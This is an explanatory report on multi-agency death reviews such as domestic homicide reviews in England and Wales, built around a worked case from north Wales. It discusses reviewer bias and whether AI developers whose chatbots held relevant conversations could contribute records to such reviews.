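# Learning from multi-agency homicide reviews to investigate harms involving AI systems

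## What multi-agency death reviews are and why AI developers come into them

In a multi-agency death review, the organisations that knew the people involved in a killing, suicide or other death pool their records to work out who knew what, when they knew it, and what anyone could have done. Police, doctors, councils, probation officers and charities all contribute. The best known kind in England and Wales is the domestic homicide review (DHR), which follows a death that resulted, or appears to have resulted, from domestic abuse. Other reviews cover deaths of children, deaths of adults with care needs, and killings with weapons. Several countries have their own versions.

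These reviews are needed because information about danger is scattered across agencies. A family doctor notes bruising, the police log two calls to the same address, a school records a run of absences, and a housing officer gets a request for new locks. The person who makes each record may see nothing alarming in it, and usually nobody has the job of putting the records together. Agencies in England and Wales hold joint meetings about domestic abuse victims at high risk, called multi-agency risk assessment conferences, but someone has to recognise the risk and refer the case first.

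Lawyers for bereaved families made this point to the Southport Inquiry, the public inquiry into the murder of three girls in the English town of Southport in July 2024. In their written submission, they review decades of child protection inquiries and conclude that children "die because everything is known, but no one connects it". The submission is advocacy, and "everything" is too strong. It is also easier to connect information once the outcome is known. Still, the lawyers could cite many official findings that agreed, including those of the 1987 inquiry into the death of Tyra Henry, where police and health services had information that never reached social workers.

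An AI developer, meaning a company that builds an AI model and holds records of its use, may now have some of the relevant evidence. A victim may have asked a chatbot how to leave safely, or a perpetrator may have asked how to track a phone, leaving a dated record of the conversation. The company's filters may also have flagged the account, and its staff may have closed it or considered a law enforcement referral, which is a decision to tell police about a user's activity without being asked. This is no longer hypothetical, because the perpetrator of the February 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, had used ChatGPT. But public bodies designed death reviews for one another before chatbots existed, and technology companies have no settled role in them.

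### Origins

The first British model came from child protection. The Southport families' lawyers trace its development from a 1945 inquiry into the death of a boy named Dennis O'Neill, through the Maria Colwell inquiry of 1974, to the Victoria Climbié inquiry of 2003, which led to local safeguarding boards for children and a statutory duty on agencies to cooperate. A routine local procedure, the serious case review, developed alongside these one-off inquiries into notorious cases. Child safeguarding practice reviews have since replaced it in England.

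Reviews of domestic killings took shape in the United States in the 1990s, when local "fatality review" teams of police, prosecutors, health workers and victims' advocates began to examine deaths together. The researcher Neil Websdale did much to spread the practice there and abroad. In Britain, the government consulted on domestic violence in 2003, and section 9 of the Domestic Violence, Crime and Victims Act 2004 provided for domestic homicide reviews (DHRs), but the section went unused for more than six years.

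A review published in November 2008, before any statutory guidance existed, showed what such reviews could do. It examined the murder of Julia Pemberton and her son William. Julia had lived with prolonged abuse and death threats, and she and her brother, Frank Mullane, had repeatedly asked for help, mainly from the police, but got no effective help. After the murders, the family put pressure on the police and went through an inquest, but still lacked answers. A local partnership in West Berkshire then carried out the review, which Websdale called a gold standard. Mullane describes the case in a foreword to *Learning from loss* (2025), a report by the Domestic Abuse Commissioner, the independent official who monitors the response to domestic abuse in England and Wales. He writes that the review answered the family's questions, described in detail what life under coercive control is like, and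 revealed serious flaws in public protection.

Mullane is not neutral about these reviews. He campaigned for them, helped the Home Office (the UK interior ministry) develop them, and runs a charity that supports bereaved families and trains the people who chair reviews. He has also read about 1,200 of them, and few others have read as many. His phrase for their purpose, to "illuminate the past to make the future safer", now appears in official guidance in England and Scotland.

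DHRs became a statutory requirement on 13 April 2011, according to the Home Office's *Domestic Homicide Reviews* (2016), an analysis of early cases. Revised guidance in 2016 changed the work substantially by bringing in suicides that followed domestic abuse. A research project cited by the Domestic Abuse Commissioner recorded 1,012 deaths between April 2020 and March 2024, of which 501 were domestic homicides and 354 were suspected suicides by victims of abuse. Often nobody is charged after a suicide, so a review may be the only proceeding that examines the abuse at length.

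### The new name and the new guidance

The name has since changed to domestic abuse related death review. In May 2026, the Home Office's *Government response to the 'learning from loss' report* (2026) still described the new name and the new statutory guidance as forthcoming. Section 19 of the *Victims and Prisoners Act 2024*, which makes the change, took effect on 15 September 2026, as Family Law's *Section 19 of the Victims and Prisoners Act 2024* reported. The guidance came out the same day and is on the Home Office's page *Domestic abuse related death reviews* (2013), which was first published in 2013. It governs cases where the local partnership received notice of the death after 15 September; earlier cases may continue under the 2016 guidance. Northern Ireland keeps the old section and the old name. Nearly all the published cases and research also use the old name, which is a good reason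 to keep saying DHR.

The legal test also changed. The old one covered violence, abuse or neglect by a relative, a partner or former partner, or a member of the same household. The new one uses the definition of domestic abuse in the Domestic Abuse Act 2021, which expressly includes controlling or coercive behaviour and economic abuse. It requires the two people to be "personally connected", and the statutory list of connections includes partners, former partners, relatives and parents of the same child, but not people who merely share a home. On a plain reading, a killing by an unrelated lodger no longer qualifies.

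### The family of reviews

| Review | Trigger | Who commissions it | Who must take part | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic homicide review (England and Wales) | Death, including suicide, that resulted or appears to have resulted from domestic abuse | Community safety partnership; the Home Secretary can order one | Police, councils, NHS bodies and probation providers, if the Home Secretary so directs | Usually, without real names; sometimes only in part or not at all |
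| Safeguarding adult review (England) | Death or serious harm of an adult with care needs, with suspected abuse or neglect and concern about how agencies worked together | Safeguarding adults board | Members of the board, including council, NHS and police | The board decides; findings go into its annual report |
| Child safeguarding practice review (England) | Death or serious harm of a child, with known or suspected abuse or neglect | Local safeguarding partners, or a national panel | Council, NHS and police, with other local agencies | Yes, unless inappropriate |
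| Offensive weapons homicide review (England and Wales, pilot) | Killing of someone aged 18 or over that involved, or probably involved, an offensive weapon | Police, councils and local NHS boards | The same bodies | Yes, unless inappropriate |
| Single Unified Safeguarding Review (Wales) | Any incident that meets the test for one or more of the separate reviews | Regional safeguarding board, with the community safety partnership | Whichever bodies the separate reviews would involve | Yes, as a rule, in a national repository |
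| Domestic homicide and suicide review (Scotland) | Death on or after 1 April 2026 with known or suspected domestic abuse | National Review Oversight Committee, which sets up a panel for each case | Public agencies, under a 2025 Act | Yes, unless the law prevents it; then a summary of recommendations |
| Fatality review team (United States) | Domestic violence deaths that the team selects; rules vary by state | State, county or city team | Varies; often voluntary | Mostly pooled findings, seldom single cases |

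A community safety partnership is a local body that brings together the council, the police, the health service and others. It appoints an independent chair and a panel of agency representatives, who reconstruct the case from each organisation's records and write a report with recommendations. Wales merged its reviews into one because a single death could trigger several at once. According to the Home Office's *Draft domestic homicide review statutory guidance* (2024), the Welsh version covers reviews of domestic homicides, harm to children and adults, killings by people with mental illness, and killings with weapons. On its page *Offensive weapons homicide reviews*, the government commits to publishing every report from the pilot scheme for weapons deaths. In Scotland a national committee oversees every case, while England leaves decisions to each local partnership.

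Two things in the table matter for AI developers. The first is that the triggers depend on the relationship between the people, the victim's age or need for care, or the weapon, and never on the technology either person used. If a man in England with no care needs and no history of domestic abuse took his own life after months of conversation with a chatbot, there would be an inquest and perhaps a lawsuit, but none of the reviews in the table. If the same man had been a victim of his partner's abuse, a DHR could follow, and what he told the chatbot might be among the most useful things the panel could read.

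The *Victims and Prisoners Act 2024* lets the Home Secretary direct chief police officers, councils, NHS bodies and probation providers to take part in a review. No private technology company is on the list of bodies that can be directed, although the Home Secretary may amend the list by order. Charities already sit on DHR panels without being listed, so a company could in principle contribute by agreement.

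### How a review differs from other proceedings

A death can lead to half a dozen official processes. These often use the same documents, but each is set up to answer a different question.

A criminal trial decides whether the prosecution has proved that a particular defendant committed a particular offence. An inquest, a coroner's public investigation, establishes who died, when, where and how, but does not decide criminal or civil liability. A civil suit decides whether one party owes another compensation. A regulator determines whether an organisation broke the rules that apply to it and, if so, what the penalty should be. A public inquiry is the most similar to a death review, because ministers set one up to find out what happened and what should change. However, it is much larger, can compel witnesses and hears most evidence in public, and governments reserve it for events of wide public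 concern.

A death review panel examines what the organisations around the people involved could have noticed or done differently, and what they should change now. It looks at how people responded, or failed to respond, to a risk they could have managed. The Home Office's 2024 draft leaves the cause of death to coroners and culpability to the criminal courts. Under the draft, a panel need not prove that domestic abuse directly caused the death, or identify a perpetrator where the police have not.

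A review panel does not have to prove causation, which would matter a good deal in a case involving a chatbot. A court hearing a compensation claim has to decide whether the product contributed to the death, which is hard to show and which the company will contest. A panel could leave that question open and still ask what the company's staff saw, how they interpreted it, and whom they could have told.

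The processes also inform one another. Isle of Wight Council's *Domestic Abuse Related Death Reviews* tells residents that a review is held in addition to an inquest. Under the 2024 draft, panels would draw on the inquest and the police investigation, and the draft noted that a review sometimes finds evidence of domestic abuse that the other processes missed. An early review can reach people while they still remember events, but it may also prejudice a trial. The English draft allowed a local partnership to commission a review and pause it during criminal proceedings. The Scottish Government's *Domestic homicide and suicide reviews*, by contrast, says that criminal proceedings should not delay a review, provided it follows a protocol that prosecutors, police and ministers have agreed. The Lord Advocate, Scotland's chief prosecutor, can pause or stop a review if necessary.

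### Learning, not blame

The Scottish guidance says that reviews "focus on learning, not blame", and the English reviews follow the same principle. A nurse or police officer who expects a disciplinary charge has good reason to write a guarded account, which does not help the panel find out why a warning was not acted on. So the panel asks why a decision made sense to the person who made it. Perhaps the officer could not see the earlier call, the form had no box for threats, or the caseload was twice what it should have been. The organisation can fix problems like these, which would remain if it only dismissed the officer.

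Organisations still have to answer for their conduct in these reviews, which Mullane's foreword describes as "not about blame, but about accountability". Blame here means a finding that a person was at fault, with a sanction attached. Accountability is the obligation to explain oneself and then to change. An organisation that takes part in a DHR has to write an analysis of its own conduct and defend it before an independent chair. The family can put questions through the chair. The report goes to the Home Secretary and the Domestic Abuse Commissioner, a Home Office board checks it before publication, and an action plan then sets out steps for the organisation to take. In Scotland, organisations can discuss whether a proposed recommendation is workable but cannot veto it.

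Critics can fairly call this soft accountability. No one loses a job or a licence because of a review, and an organisation can accept a recommendation and then not act on it. The Domestic Abuse Commissioner wrote in 2025 that there had never been any national oversight of whether agencies carried out recommendations. Public bodies are at least accountable in other ways, because councils answer to voters and health services to ministers. A private company that took part on no-blame terms would answer to neither, and would be protected from blame while escaping most of the obligations that are supposed to balance that protection.

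The principle governs only what the panel does with its findings, so it does not give anyone immunity. An employer can still discipline the officer, a prosecutor can still bring charges, and a family that has read the report can still sue.

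## How a review reconstructs a death

A DHR follows a set order of steps, from the first notice of a death to a published report. The Home Office's 2024 draft guidance describes these steps in the most detail. The final guidance of September 2026 may differ on some points, but the 2016 version already had most of the steps.

| Step | Who does it | What it produces | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
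| Notification | Usually the police; relatives or other bodies can do it too | Dated written notice to the community safety partnership | Nobody connects the death with abuse |
| Decision to review | The partnership, within four weeks | Scoping review giving reasons and the family's views | An awkward case quietly dropped |
| Securing of records | Each organisation, on request | Preserved files and a first account of contact | Lost or altered evidence |
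| Appointment of chair and panel | The partnership | Statement of the chair's independence; list of member agencies | Agencies marking their own work |
| Terms of reference | The chair, with the panel; the family comments | Lines of enquiry, time window, list of contributors | Questions chosen to suit the answers |
| Individual management reviews (IMRs) | An author in each organisation with no part in the case | Account and analysis of that organisation's contact | Staff judging their own decisions |
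| Combined chronology | The chair | One timeline from all the records | Each agency seeing only its own part |
| Interviews | The chair | Notes, and often a short portrait of the victim | Taking the files for the whole story |
| Analysis | Chair and panel | Findings | A list of events with no explanation |
| Recommendations | Chair, panel and agencies | Numbered proposals | Findings that lead nowhere |
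| Action plan | The partnership, with the agencies | Actions with owners, dates and intended outcomes | Promises that belong to nobody |
| Quality assurance | A Home Office board | Feedback letter | A thin or one-sided report |
| Publication | The partnership and the Home Office | Anonymised report in a national library | Lessons that stay local; harm to the family's privacy |

*Report into the death of 'Dawn' in April 2022* (Norman, 2024) examined how services had dealt with a 45-year-old woman from Bangor in north Wales. "Dawn" is a pseudonym that her family chose. The police concluded that she had taken her own life. The coroner found that she died as a result of her own actions, but that it was "possible, but not probable" that she meant to die. Relatives then told the police about abuse by her partner, "Sean". The police charged him with controlling and coercive behaviour from 2016 to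 2022, but he died in March 2023, before a court could test the evidence.

### Setting up the review

North Wales Police told the local partnership about Dawn's death on 16 May 2022 and advised it to wait for more detail. When they met on 1 July, they disagreed about whether the case needed a DHR. The partnership argued that it did, and got agreement on 12 July. Disagreements like this are likely after an apparent suicide, because the link with domestic abuse may rest on what relatives say in the following weeks.

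Under the 2024 draft, a partnership that decides against a review has to send its reasons to the Home Office board. If the board disagrees and the partnership stands by its decision, the Home Secretary decides. The draft also lists circumstances that favour a review, including that the victim had no contact with any agency. There would be few records to examine in such a case, but a panel can still ask why someone in danger never reached a service, or never thought it worth trying.

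The partnership appointed Nicki Norman as chair in August 2022. She had worked on domestic abuse for over 30 years and had never worked in north Wales. The official training for chairs was optional then, but the Home Office made it compulsory for new appointments from May 2026. None of the panel members had dealt with the couple or directly managed anyone who had. The panel included specialists from Welsh Women's Aid and from Gorwel, the local domestic abuse service. Neither organisation supplied an IMR, and specialists in that position can question the other agencies' accounts without having to defend their own organisation's records.

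The terms of reference contained fourteen lines of enquiry, including whether there were signs of abuse, whether Dawn had chances to talk about it, what might have stopped her, and whether agencies shared what they knew. The review period ran from January 2017 until Dawn's death, to cover her known relationship with Sean.

The choice of window largely determines what a panel can find. If the window is too short, a pattern may look like a single incident. If it is too long, the panel has too many records to examine properly, and any old trouble can start to look like a step towards the death. Norman dealt with this by including relevant earlier material, such as Dawn's successful treatment for drug dependence from 2012 and a GP's 2015 report of violence by a previous partner.

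### Records, IMRs and the combined chronology

Ten organisations were asked early on to say what contact they had had and to preserve their written records. The request came too late for one set of records. Dawn had told a Citizens Advice adviser in January 2017 that Women's Aid was involved in her case, but Norman could not find out how, probably because the local branch had since lost the contract to run the service. Evidence can be lost in this way without anyone hiding or destroying it.

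Five organisations then wrote IMRs: the police, the ambulance service, Citizens Advice, the Department for Work and Pensions (which runs the benefits system), and the health board, which covered both the GP surgery and mental health services. Four others had had less contact and wrote short reports: Adra (Dawn's landlord, a housing association), the council's children's services, the council's One Stop Shop, and the substance misuse service.

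An IMR author begins with a chronology of the organisation's contact with the people in the case. Under the template in the 2024 draft, the author identifies the staff involved and notes whether anyone interviewed them. The author then checks what staff did against the law, the guidance and internal policy. The template also covers staff working conditions, such as training, supervision and leadership, and any changes the organisation should make. A company taking part in a review would presumably have to produce something similar.

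An IMR is an organisation's account of itself, which is its obvious weakness. Its author had no part in the case but works for the organisation, and in Dawn's review a senior manager signed off each IMR before the panel saw it. The main check is that authors bring their drafts to the panel and answer questions.

One passage in Norman's report shows how a chair can challenge an agency's analysis. In October 2020, police officers went to Dawn's home, where Sean had a head injury. Both of them said he had caused it himself, although the first message to the police had blamed her. The police IMR author thought the officers might have considered arresting Dawn, and that unconscious bias about women might have held them back. The police reflected that an arrest could have been a chance to learn more about the relationship. Norman reports this view, then counters it with research suggesting that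 many women arrested in such situations had been defending themselves.

The chair merges all these accounts into the combined chronology. The 2024 draft tells chairs not to set out each agency's contact in turn, although that is easier to write. The chronology should also note each time someone saw the victim, the perpetrator or a child, and whether anyone asked what that person wanted.

Two entries about Dawn's health show why the merging matters. According to the GP surgery, a doctor tried to ring her on 7 December 2020 about a request for medication. The surgery then left a voicemail and sent a letter asking her to book an appointment, but she did not respond, and it had no further contact with her. On 4 March 2021, Dawn had a telephone assessment for benefits, with her son's help. She said she had told the surgery in December that her mental health was getting worse, and that she was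 still waiting for the telephone appointment it had promised. Her son had been emailing the surgery and received replies about delays caused by Covid-19.

From the surgery's file alone, Dawn appears to have stopped engaging, but according to the benefits file she was waiting for a phone call. She may have missed the letter, or the surgery may have lost track of her request. The benefits assessor also reported on a form for the GP that Dawn's mental health had deteriorated over four or five months and that she was drinking and using drugs every day. The combined chronology contains no response from the surgery.

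Norman criticises the surgery for not recording which medication Dawn had asked for, and repeats Dawn's version in a passage on the pandemic, but does not settle which account is right. The son's emails might have settled this. The 2024 draft tells panels to challenge any claim that a victim "did not engage with services", and that instruction is meant for entries like this one.

### What family and friends add

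Relatives may be witnesses in a criminal case, so the police at first advised Norman not to contact Dawn's family. Norman wrote to the family in November 2022 and spoke to Dawn's mother the following spring. Dawn's sister agreed to represent the family and attended a panel meeting in June 2023 to raise their questions and concerns. Sean's former partner, "Angharad", declined to take part. Because of the investigation, Norman did not approach Sean, so the panel relied on his police interview.

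The family knew far more than any agency did. Dawn had shown her mother bruises and said that Sean caused them. Relatives said he had taken control of her bank card and removed the doors inside the house. After her death, neighbours told the police that the couple had argued almost daily. The family had kept quiet because they feared Sean would take it out on Dawn and people in their community preferred to sort things out themselves. A panel working only from agency files would have missed nearly all of this.

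Relatives' accounts have weaknesses too. The family pieced theirs together in conversation after the death, already knowing how things ended. But agency files are incomplete, since they contain only what someone thought worth writing down. The draft warns panels against a "hierarchy of testimony" in which an official record automatically outranks a sister's memory.

Under the draft, chairs should consult the victim's family before approaching a perpetrator, and focus on what help or intervention the perpetrator received. A perpetrator may be the only person who can say whether a programme or a police warning made any difference, but he also has a strong motive to blame the victim, who cannot dispute his account.

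### From a chronology entry to a missed signal

A long chronology contains dozens of entries that look ominous to a reader who knows about the death. To decide which were missed signals, a panel has to work out what was known and by whom, what policy required, and what staff did. It also has to ask why those actions made sense to staff at the time, and what a different action could plausibly have changed.

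One report to the police illustrates all of these questions. On 23 August 2021, Angharad complained that Sean was harassing her online. She added that their daughter no longer wanted to visit him because the girl had seen him hit his current partner. The police now had a second-hand account of an assault, with a witness they could identify and a victim they could have traced. National rules required them to record a crime, and they did so the next day.

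A sergeant then closed the case because the report lacked detail and the sergeant wrongly took it for a duplicate of a crime recorded in September 2017, in which Angharad, not Dawn, was the victim. As a result, nobody linked Dawn to the new record. Children's services also received the information, but closed the matter because the event was in the past and the children were not seeing Sean.

Norman establishes that the sergeant was confused but doesn't explain why. One possibility is that Angharad had been reporting Sean to the police for years, over parking, social media posts and threats, so one more entry about an old assault could easily have looked like a repeat. The cause matters because a records system that made old reports hard to tell apart would need a different remedy from an overloaded supervisor.

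Norman is cautious about what another action might have changed. Dawn had turned officers away before, so a visit might have achieved little, and an unannounced one might have made things worse at home. But the police could have spoken to the child, or written down why they chose not to. Norman calls this a missed opportunity, though none of the report's fifteen recommendations deals with it directly. The closest the report comes is a general lesson that agencies should consult victims wherever it is safe.

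The link between the record and the panel's recommendation is clearer for the refused risk assessments. Officers use a standard list of questions to judge how much danger a victim is in, and Dawn declined to answer them in October 2020 and again in June 2021. In June, a member of the public had reported a couple fighting on a golf course, then told officers that he had heard an argument but seen no assault. The officers took Dawn and Sean to their separate homes. They took no further action because Dawn had not answered the questions and nobody had disclosed an offence.

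The procedure depended on answers from the person at risk, although the police already had relevant information about Sean. In September 2017, agencies had met to discuss his behaviour towards Angharad and noted that he had a new partner. Under a national disclosure scheme, a detective inspector authorised officers to warn Dawn about his history of violence. Officers tried several times to reach her, but the files contain no record that anyone warned her.

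Norman concluded that refusals had blocked both the risk assessment and any joint response by agencies. The police now expect officers to complete the form using their own judgement when people will not answer. The recommendations support this with a staff briefing and a new assessment tool designed to make coercive control easier to recognise. North Wales had not set a date for introducing the tool when Norman finished the report.

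The remedy that followed from the health findings was less convincing. In September 2018, Dawn told a nurse that she had been drinking heavily for months, felt more depressed and was struggling to cope. The nurse got her a GP appointment the same day. The GP referred her to a skin specialist for her psoriasis and, as far as the record shows, did nothing about her other problems. National guidance lists depression and alcohol misuse as possible indicators of domestic abuse. The health board's own policy was that staff should ask about abuse, but nobody asked Dawn.

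One of the resulting recommendations is for the mental health service to check how often its community teams ask patients about abuse, but Dawn was not a patient of that service during the period. Another is for GP practices to review how many staff have completed their training. In June 2023, 70.8% of the health board's staff were up to date, up from March 2022 but below the 85% target. But a GP who has completed the training may still spend a whole appointment on psoriasis without asking about abuse.

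### Recommendations, checking and publication

Six of the fifteen recommendations were for agencies jointly. The other nine were for single organisations, which had proposed some of them in their own IMRs. One of the joint recommendations was to tell the public what families can do when they are worried about a relative, and it was based directly on what Dawn's family had said.

An action plan should turn each recommendation into something people can check. The template in the 2024 draft has columns for the action, the lead agency, the responsible person, milestones and a target date. It also has columns for the intended outcome and, later, whether the action achieved it. Recording the result matters because an agency can complete an action such as "deliver training" without changing how anyone treats a victim.

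The local partnership sent Dawn's report to the Home Office in February 2024 and received permission to publish in August, more than two years after her death. The Home Office board checks whether a report has suitable terms of reference, thorough analysis, appropriate lessons and the family's views, or an explanation of why those views are missing. Under the draft, its members vote on whether a report can be published or must come back to be checked again. Partly to clear backlogs, the Home Office set up a new board in September 2025 that includes outside appointees as well as the public agencies.

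Before publication, the chair removes details that could identify people. The 2024 draft guidance allows only months and years, and rules out place names and the sex or exact age of children. Norman worked under the older guidance and gives exact dates for most events. Exact dates help people learn from a case. For instance, a reader can see that the police recorded and closed the assault report within a day or so of receiving it, which they couldn't tell if both entries read "August 2021".

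### Rapid reviews and the systems approach

Child safeguarding has a much faster first stage. When a case in England meets the test for a child safeguarding practice review, the council must notify a national panel. The government's guidance, *Working Together to Safeguard Children*, then gives local agencies 15 working days to complete a rapid review. They collect the readily available facts, check whether any child needs immediate protection, and decide whether they are likely to learn anything more from a full review. The scoping review in the 2024 draft serves a similar purpose for DHRs and must be completed in four weeks.

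In fifteen days, reviewers can search files, but they seldom have time to talk properly to staff or a grieving family. In Dawn's case, a quick search would probably have found the undelivered warning and the refused risk assessments, but it could hardly have included what the sister told the panel a year later. A rapid review is therefore best at finding urgent, visible failures, which agencies can fix while a longer review is getting started.

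Critics of the slower reviews have often faulted their reasoning. In 2010 the government asked Eileen Munro, a professor at the London School of Economics and a former social worker, to examine child protection in England. In *The Munro Review of Child Protection* (2011), she argued that reviews of children's deaths were good at establishing what staff had done wrong but poor at explaining why. They tended to recommend more procedures and training. As the rules accumulated, social workers spent more time complying with them and less with families. Munro recommended that reviews adopt a systems approach, which treats an individual's mistake as the starting point for investigation.

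*Learning Together to Safeguard Children* (Fish, Munro and Bairstow, 2008) adapted accident investigation methods from aviation and health care for the Social Care Institute for Excellence, a charity that advises on social care practice. Reviewers talk individually to the staff involved and try to reconstruct how the case looked to them at the time. They pick out the most important episodes and identify what influenced decisions in each, such as a form, a workload or a habit of deferring to doctors. Then they ask whether the same influences are affecting other cases today. The review ends with findings for the local board to think through, to avoid producing another list of instructions.

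Dawn's GP surgery would be a good subject for this method because twice, in 2018 and 2022, a colleague passed on a worry about alcohol and the GP dealt with the physical complaint. In March 2022, a sexual health consultant told the surgery that Sean was drinking a bottle of vodka a day. The surgery offered him an appointment for the next day, at which the GP treated his skin and bowel complaints and, judging by the notes, did not raise his drinking.

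A systems reviewer would want to know whether the colleague's message appeared on the GP's screen, how long the appointment lasted, and what the patient asked for first. The answers might suggest changing how the surgery passes on concerns, which training would not do. Norman lists the panel's sources as documents, the inquest, family interviews, the police interview with Sean and its own discussions. The panel left any interviews with frontline staff to the IMR authors, and the published report includes little of what staff were thinking.

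The systems approach has its own problems. It depends on staff having accurate memories and speaking frankly, which is hard if they fear for their jobs. A pattern found in one case may not exist in others, so someone has to check. Almost any decision can look reasonable with enough context, so reviewers still have to say when practice was not good enough.

### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Everyone on a review panel knows that the person died, and this distorts their judgement in two ways. Hindsight bias makes the death seem more predictable than it was. Outcome bias makes a decision seem worse because it turned out badly, even if it was sensible given what people knew at the time.

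Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975) is the classic study of hindsight. Participants read about events such as a little-known conflict between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814, and estimated how likely each of several outcomes had been. Those who were first told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it as more likely than those who were not told, whether or not it was true. Being told an outcome also changed which facts in the description they considered important. Most did not notice the effect, and when Fischhoff asked others to answer as if they did not know the outcome, they could not do so reliably. Reviewers do a very similar task when they pick out the important entries in a chronology.

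In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described medical decisions and gambles to students and varied only the outcomes. In one case, a surgeon knew the odds of success and chose to operate. Students thought less of the surgeon's reasoning when the patient died than when the patient recovered, even though the surgeon had the same information and odds. The students who were asked whether outcomes should affect their judgments said no, but their judgments still depended on the outcomes.

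Professional experience does not prevent the problem. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) sent 112 anaesthetists 21 case histories, each of which had two versions. The care was identical, but the patient's injury was temporary in one version and permanent in the other. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of reviewers who judged the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. A death review panel does much the same job, and in a DHR the outcome is always the most serious one, death.

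An entry from January 2021 shows how easily this could happen with Dawn. Late one night, a man rang for an ambulance because a woman in nightclothes was sitting on a doorstep in the cold. Earlier he had heard her shouting and banging on the door to be let in. He rang back to cancel because she did not want an ambulance. He had given her a blanket and told her partner to go home and open the door. A reader who knows about the later criminal charge sees an abused woman shut out of her home, whereas the call handler heard about someone who seemed drunk but alert, with a neighbour looking after her. Norman includes the call in the chronology but does not count it as a missed opportunity.

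Reviewers have several ways to limit these biases, though some work better than others. Appointing an independent chair doesn't help much, because the chair also knows how the case ended. Good intentions don't help much either, since Fischhoff found in later experiments that warning people about hindsight bias did little to reduce it. The 2024 draft calls for panels to take "tangible actions" against conscious and unconscious bias but doesn't specify which.

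Practices that help reviewers see a decision as it looked at the time are more useful. Panels can judge staff by the policy then in force and the information each person had, and a good IMR provides both. They can also ask staff what else was going on that day. Recording good practice helps too, because it makes reviewers look for sound decisions in a case that ended badly. Norman, for example, praises the police for going house to house in October 2020 to check the couple's account of Sean's injury.

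Some experimental evidence supports making people argue the other side. In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (1988), Arkes, Faust, Guilmette and colleagues gave a case history to 194 neuropsychologists and told some of them the correct diagnosis. Fewer showed the bias if they first had to write down a reason why each possible diagnosis might have been right. A panel could similarly ask, for each worrying entry in a chronology, what innocent explanation the staff might have had in mind, and what they would think of it now if Dawn were alive.

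The lack of any comparison is the hardest problem to correct from inside a single case. North Wales Police recorded 5,141 domestic abuse incidents in the year to March 2022, and agencies in the region held high-risk meetings about 1,984 cases. Many of those files must have contained arguments, heavy drinking and refused risk assessments. Dawn's panel could not know how many did, or how few of those cases ended in a death.

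## Four views on what such reviews can offer

People who have read many reports like Dawn's disagree about what those reports are good for. Some want more reviews, and someone to make agencies act on them. Others think the money would save more lives if spent elsewhere. The Tumbler Ridge shooting has drawn in people who are concerned about an AI company's conduct and would look first to the courts or to the company itself. The first two views originally concerned public agencies, so applying them to AI developers is an inference. Several people hold parts of more than one view.

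### Reviews find what nothing else finds

Frank Mullane feared in July 2006, when the review of his sister's and nephew's murders was still only planned, that it would fail to draw out lessons from the mistakes in the case (Atkinson, 2006, *Ending the cycle of domestic violence*). The finished review changed his mind. In his foreword to the Domestic Abuse Commissioner's 2025 report, he writes that the review, unlike the inquest before it, managed "to uncover all that we needed to know". He likens the family's part in it to "active democracy", in which citizens challenge and question public services.

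Mullane expects reviews to give families answers. He writes that they should also reduce domestic abuse and the deaths it causes, provided people do the work of changing practice in response to the findings.

The Commissioner, Nicole Jacobs, thinks that reviews already contain lessons that could save lives, but that government wastes them. Families wait three years on average for a review to finish. Recommendations then stall in government departments, or local agencies abandon them for lack of money or national guidance. Jacobs wants a national oversight mechanism to track what happens to each recommendation, and has tested one with local partnerships and police and crime commissioners. It would examine completed actions as closely as unfinished ones, since an agency can mark an action complete without changing much. She also hopes that AI tools will help agencies draw lessons from reviews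 faster.

Jacobs is also concerned about deaths that nobody reviews, which leave some families without any formal investigation. Research she cites by two women's organisations, the Centre for Women's Justice and Imkaan, found that reviews of suicides among Black and minoritised women often happen only because the family pushes for a review.

If a review is valuable because it brings scattered records together, any missing records weaken it, and a chatbot company may hold some of them. On this view, a developer should contribute its records and answer the family's questions, as a police force or health board does. Mullane and Jacobs were not writing about AI companies, but their arguments apply to them with little change.

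A related argument comes from British Columbia, whose government announced in July 2026 that it had hired lawyers to pursue OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge. In *Before suing OpenAI, B.C. government needs to look in the mirror*, Lilly (2026) complained that the province had gone after a company before examining itself, though she did not object to a lawsuit if the law supported one. Lilly is a communications professional, but she wrote as the mother of two neurodivergent children who had spent years seeking help from the youth mental health system. Press reports suggested that the perpetrator had been in contact with mental health and other public services. Lilly wanted to know whether that care was timely, whether anyone had a chance to step in earlier, and whether staff had the resources they needed.

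These questions are much like the ones Norman's panel asked about Dawn. A lawsuit against OpenAI will not necessarily answer them, because it is about OpenAI's conduct, and the province has an obvious interest in keeping the focus on OpenAI. Lilly called the province's approach "scapegoating". A coroner's inquest was already planned, but she thought it would be too limited and asked for a full public inquiry into both the role of AI and the performance of public institutions. Such an inquiry would have the same people examine the conduct of both a developer and the public services, as a death review could.

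### Reviews promise more than they deliver

The most developed case against expanding reviews concerns killings with weapons. In *Learning from tragedy?* (2025), the criminologists Susie Hulley of Cambridge and Tara Young of the University of Kent examined the offensive weapons homicide reviews that the government began piloting in parts of London, the West Midlands and South Wales in April 2023. The government had published no results from the pilot when they wrote, and the Home Office refused their request for data because it planned to publish an evaluation. Hulley and Young therefore drew on older kinds of review, including DHRs, child death reviews and inquiries into killings by psychiatric patients.

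Hulley and Young concede four benefits. By holding a review, the state shows a bereaved family and the public that it takes the death seriously. A review can give relatives information they would not otherwise get, especially when the killer pleads guilty and there is no trial. Reports collected in one place would give researchers details about weapons killings that no public dataset contains. A review can also help local agencies improve their practice.

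They doubt that the reviews serve their official purpose of preventing killings. They point out that the number of domestic homicides did not fall after DHRs began. They also quote the Home Office's own impact assessment of the new reviews, which found no studies showing that good reviews reduce later homicides.

Several of their reasons concern what happens to a finished report. No law requires agencies to act on the recommendations, and no money comes with them. Staff may never read the report. Hulley and Young cite a study of 39 social work practitioners, few of whom had read more than four reports of inquiries into killings by psychiatric patients. They had all read the famous report on the case of Christopher Clunis, which reads like a story. Practitioners may therefore form their idea of the whole problem from its most dramatic case. A further difficulty with violence between young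 people is that reviewers can often list the dangers a young man faced without finding any one agency responsible for dealing with them.

Hulley and Young also argue that the choice of cases could make the reviews misleading. The pilot covered a killing only if the police, council or health board had, or could expect to have, information about the victim or a perpetrator. Social services know a disproportionate number of children from mixed ethnic backgrounds, and schools permanently exclude Black Caribbean, Gypsy, Roma and Traveller pupils at the highest rates. Reviews of cases selected this way would therefore overstate how often these young people are involved in killings.

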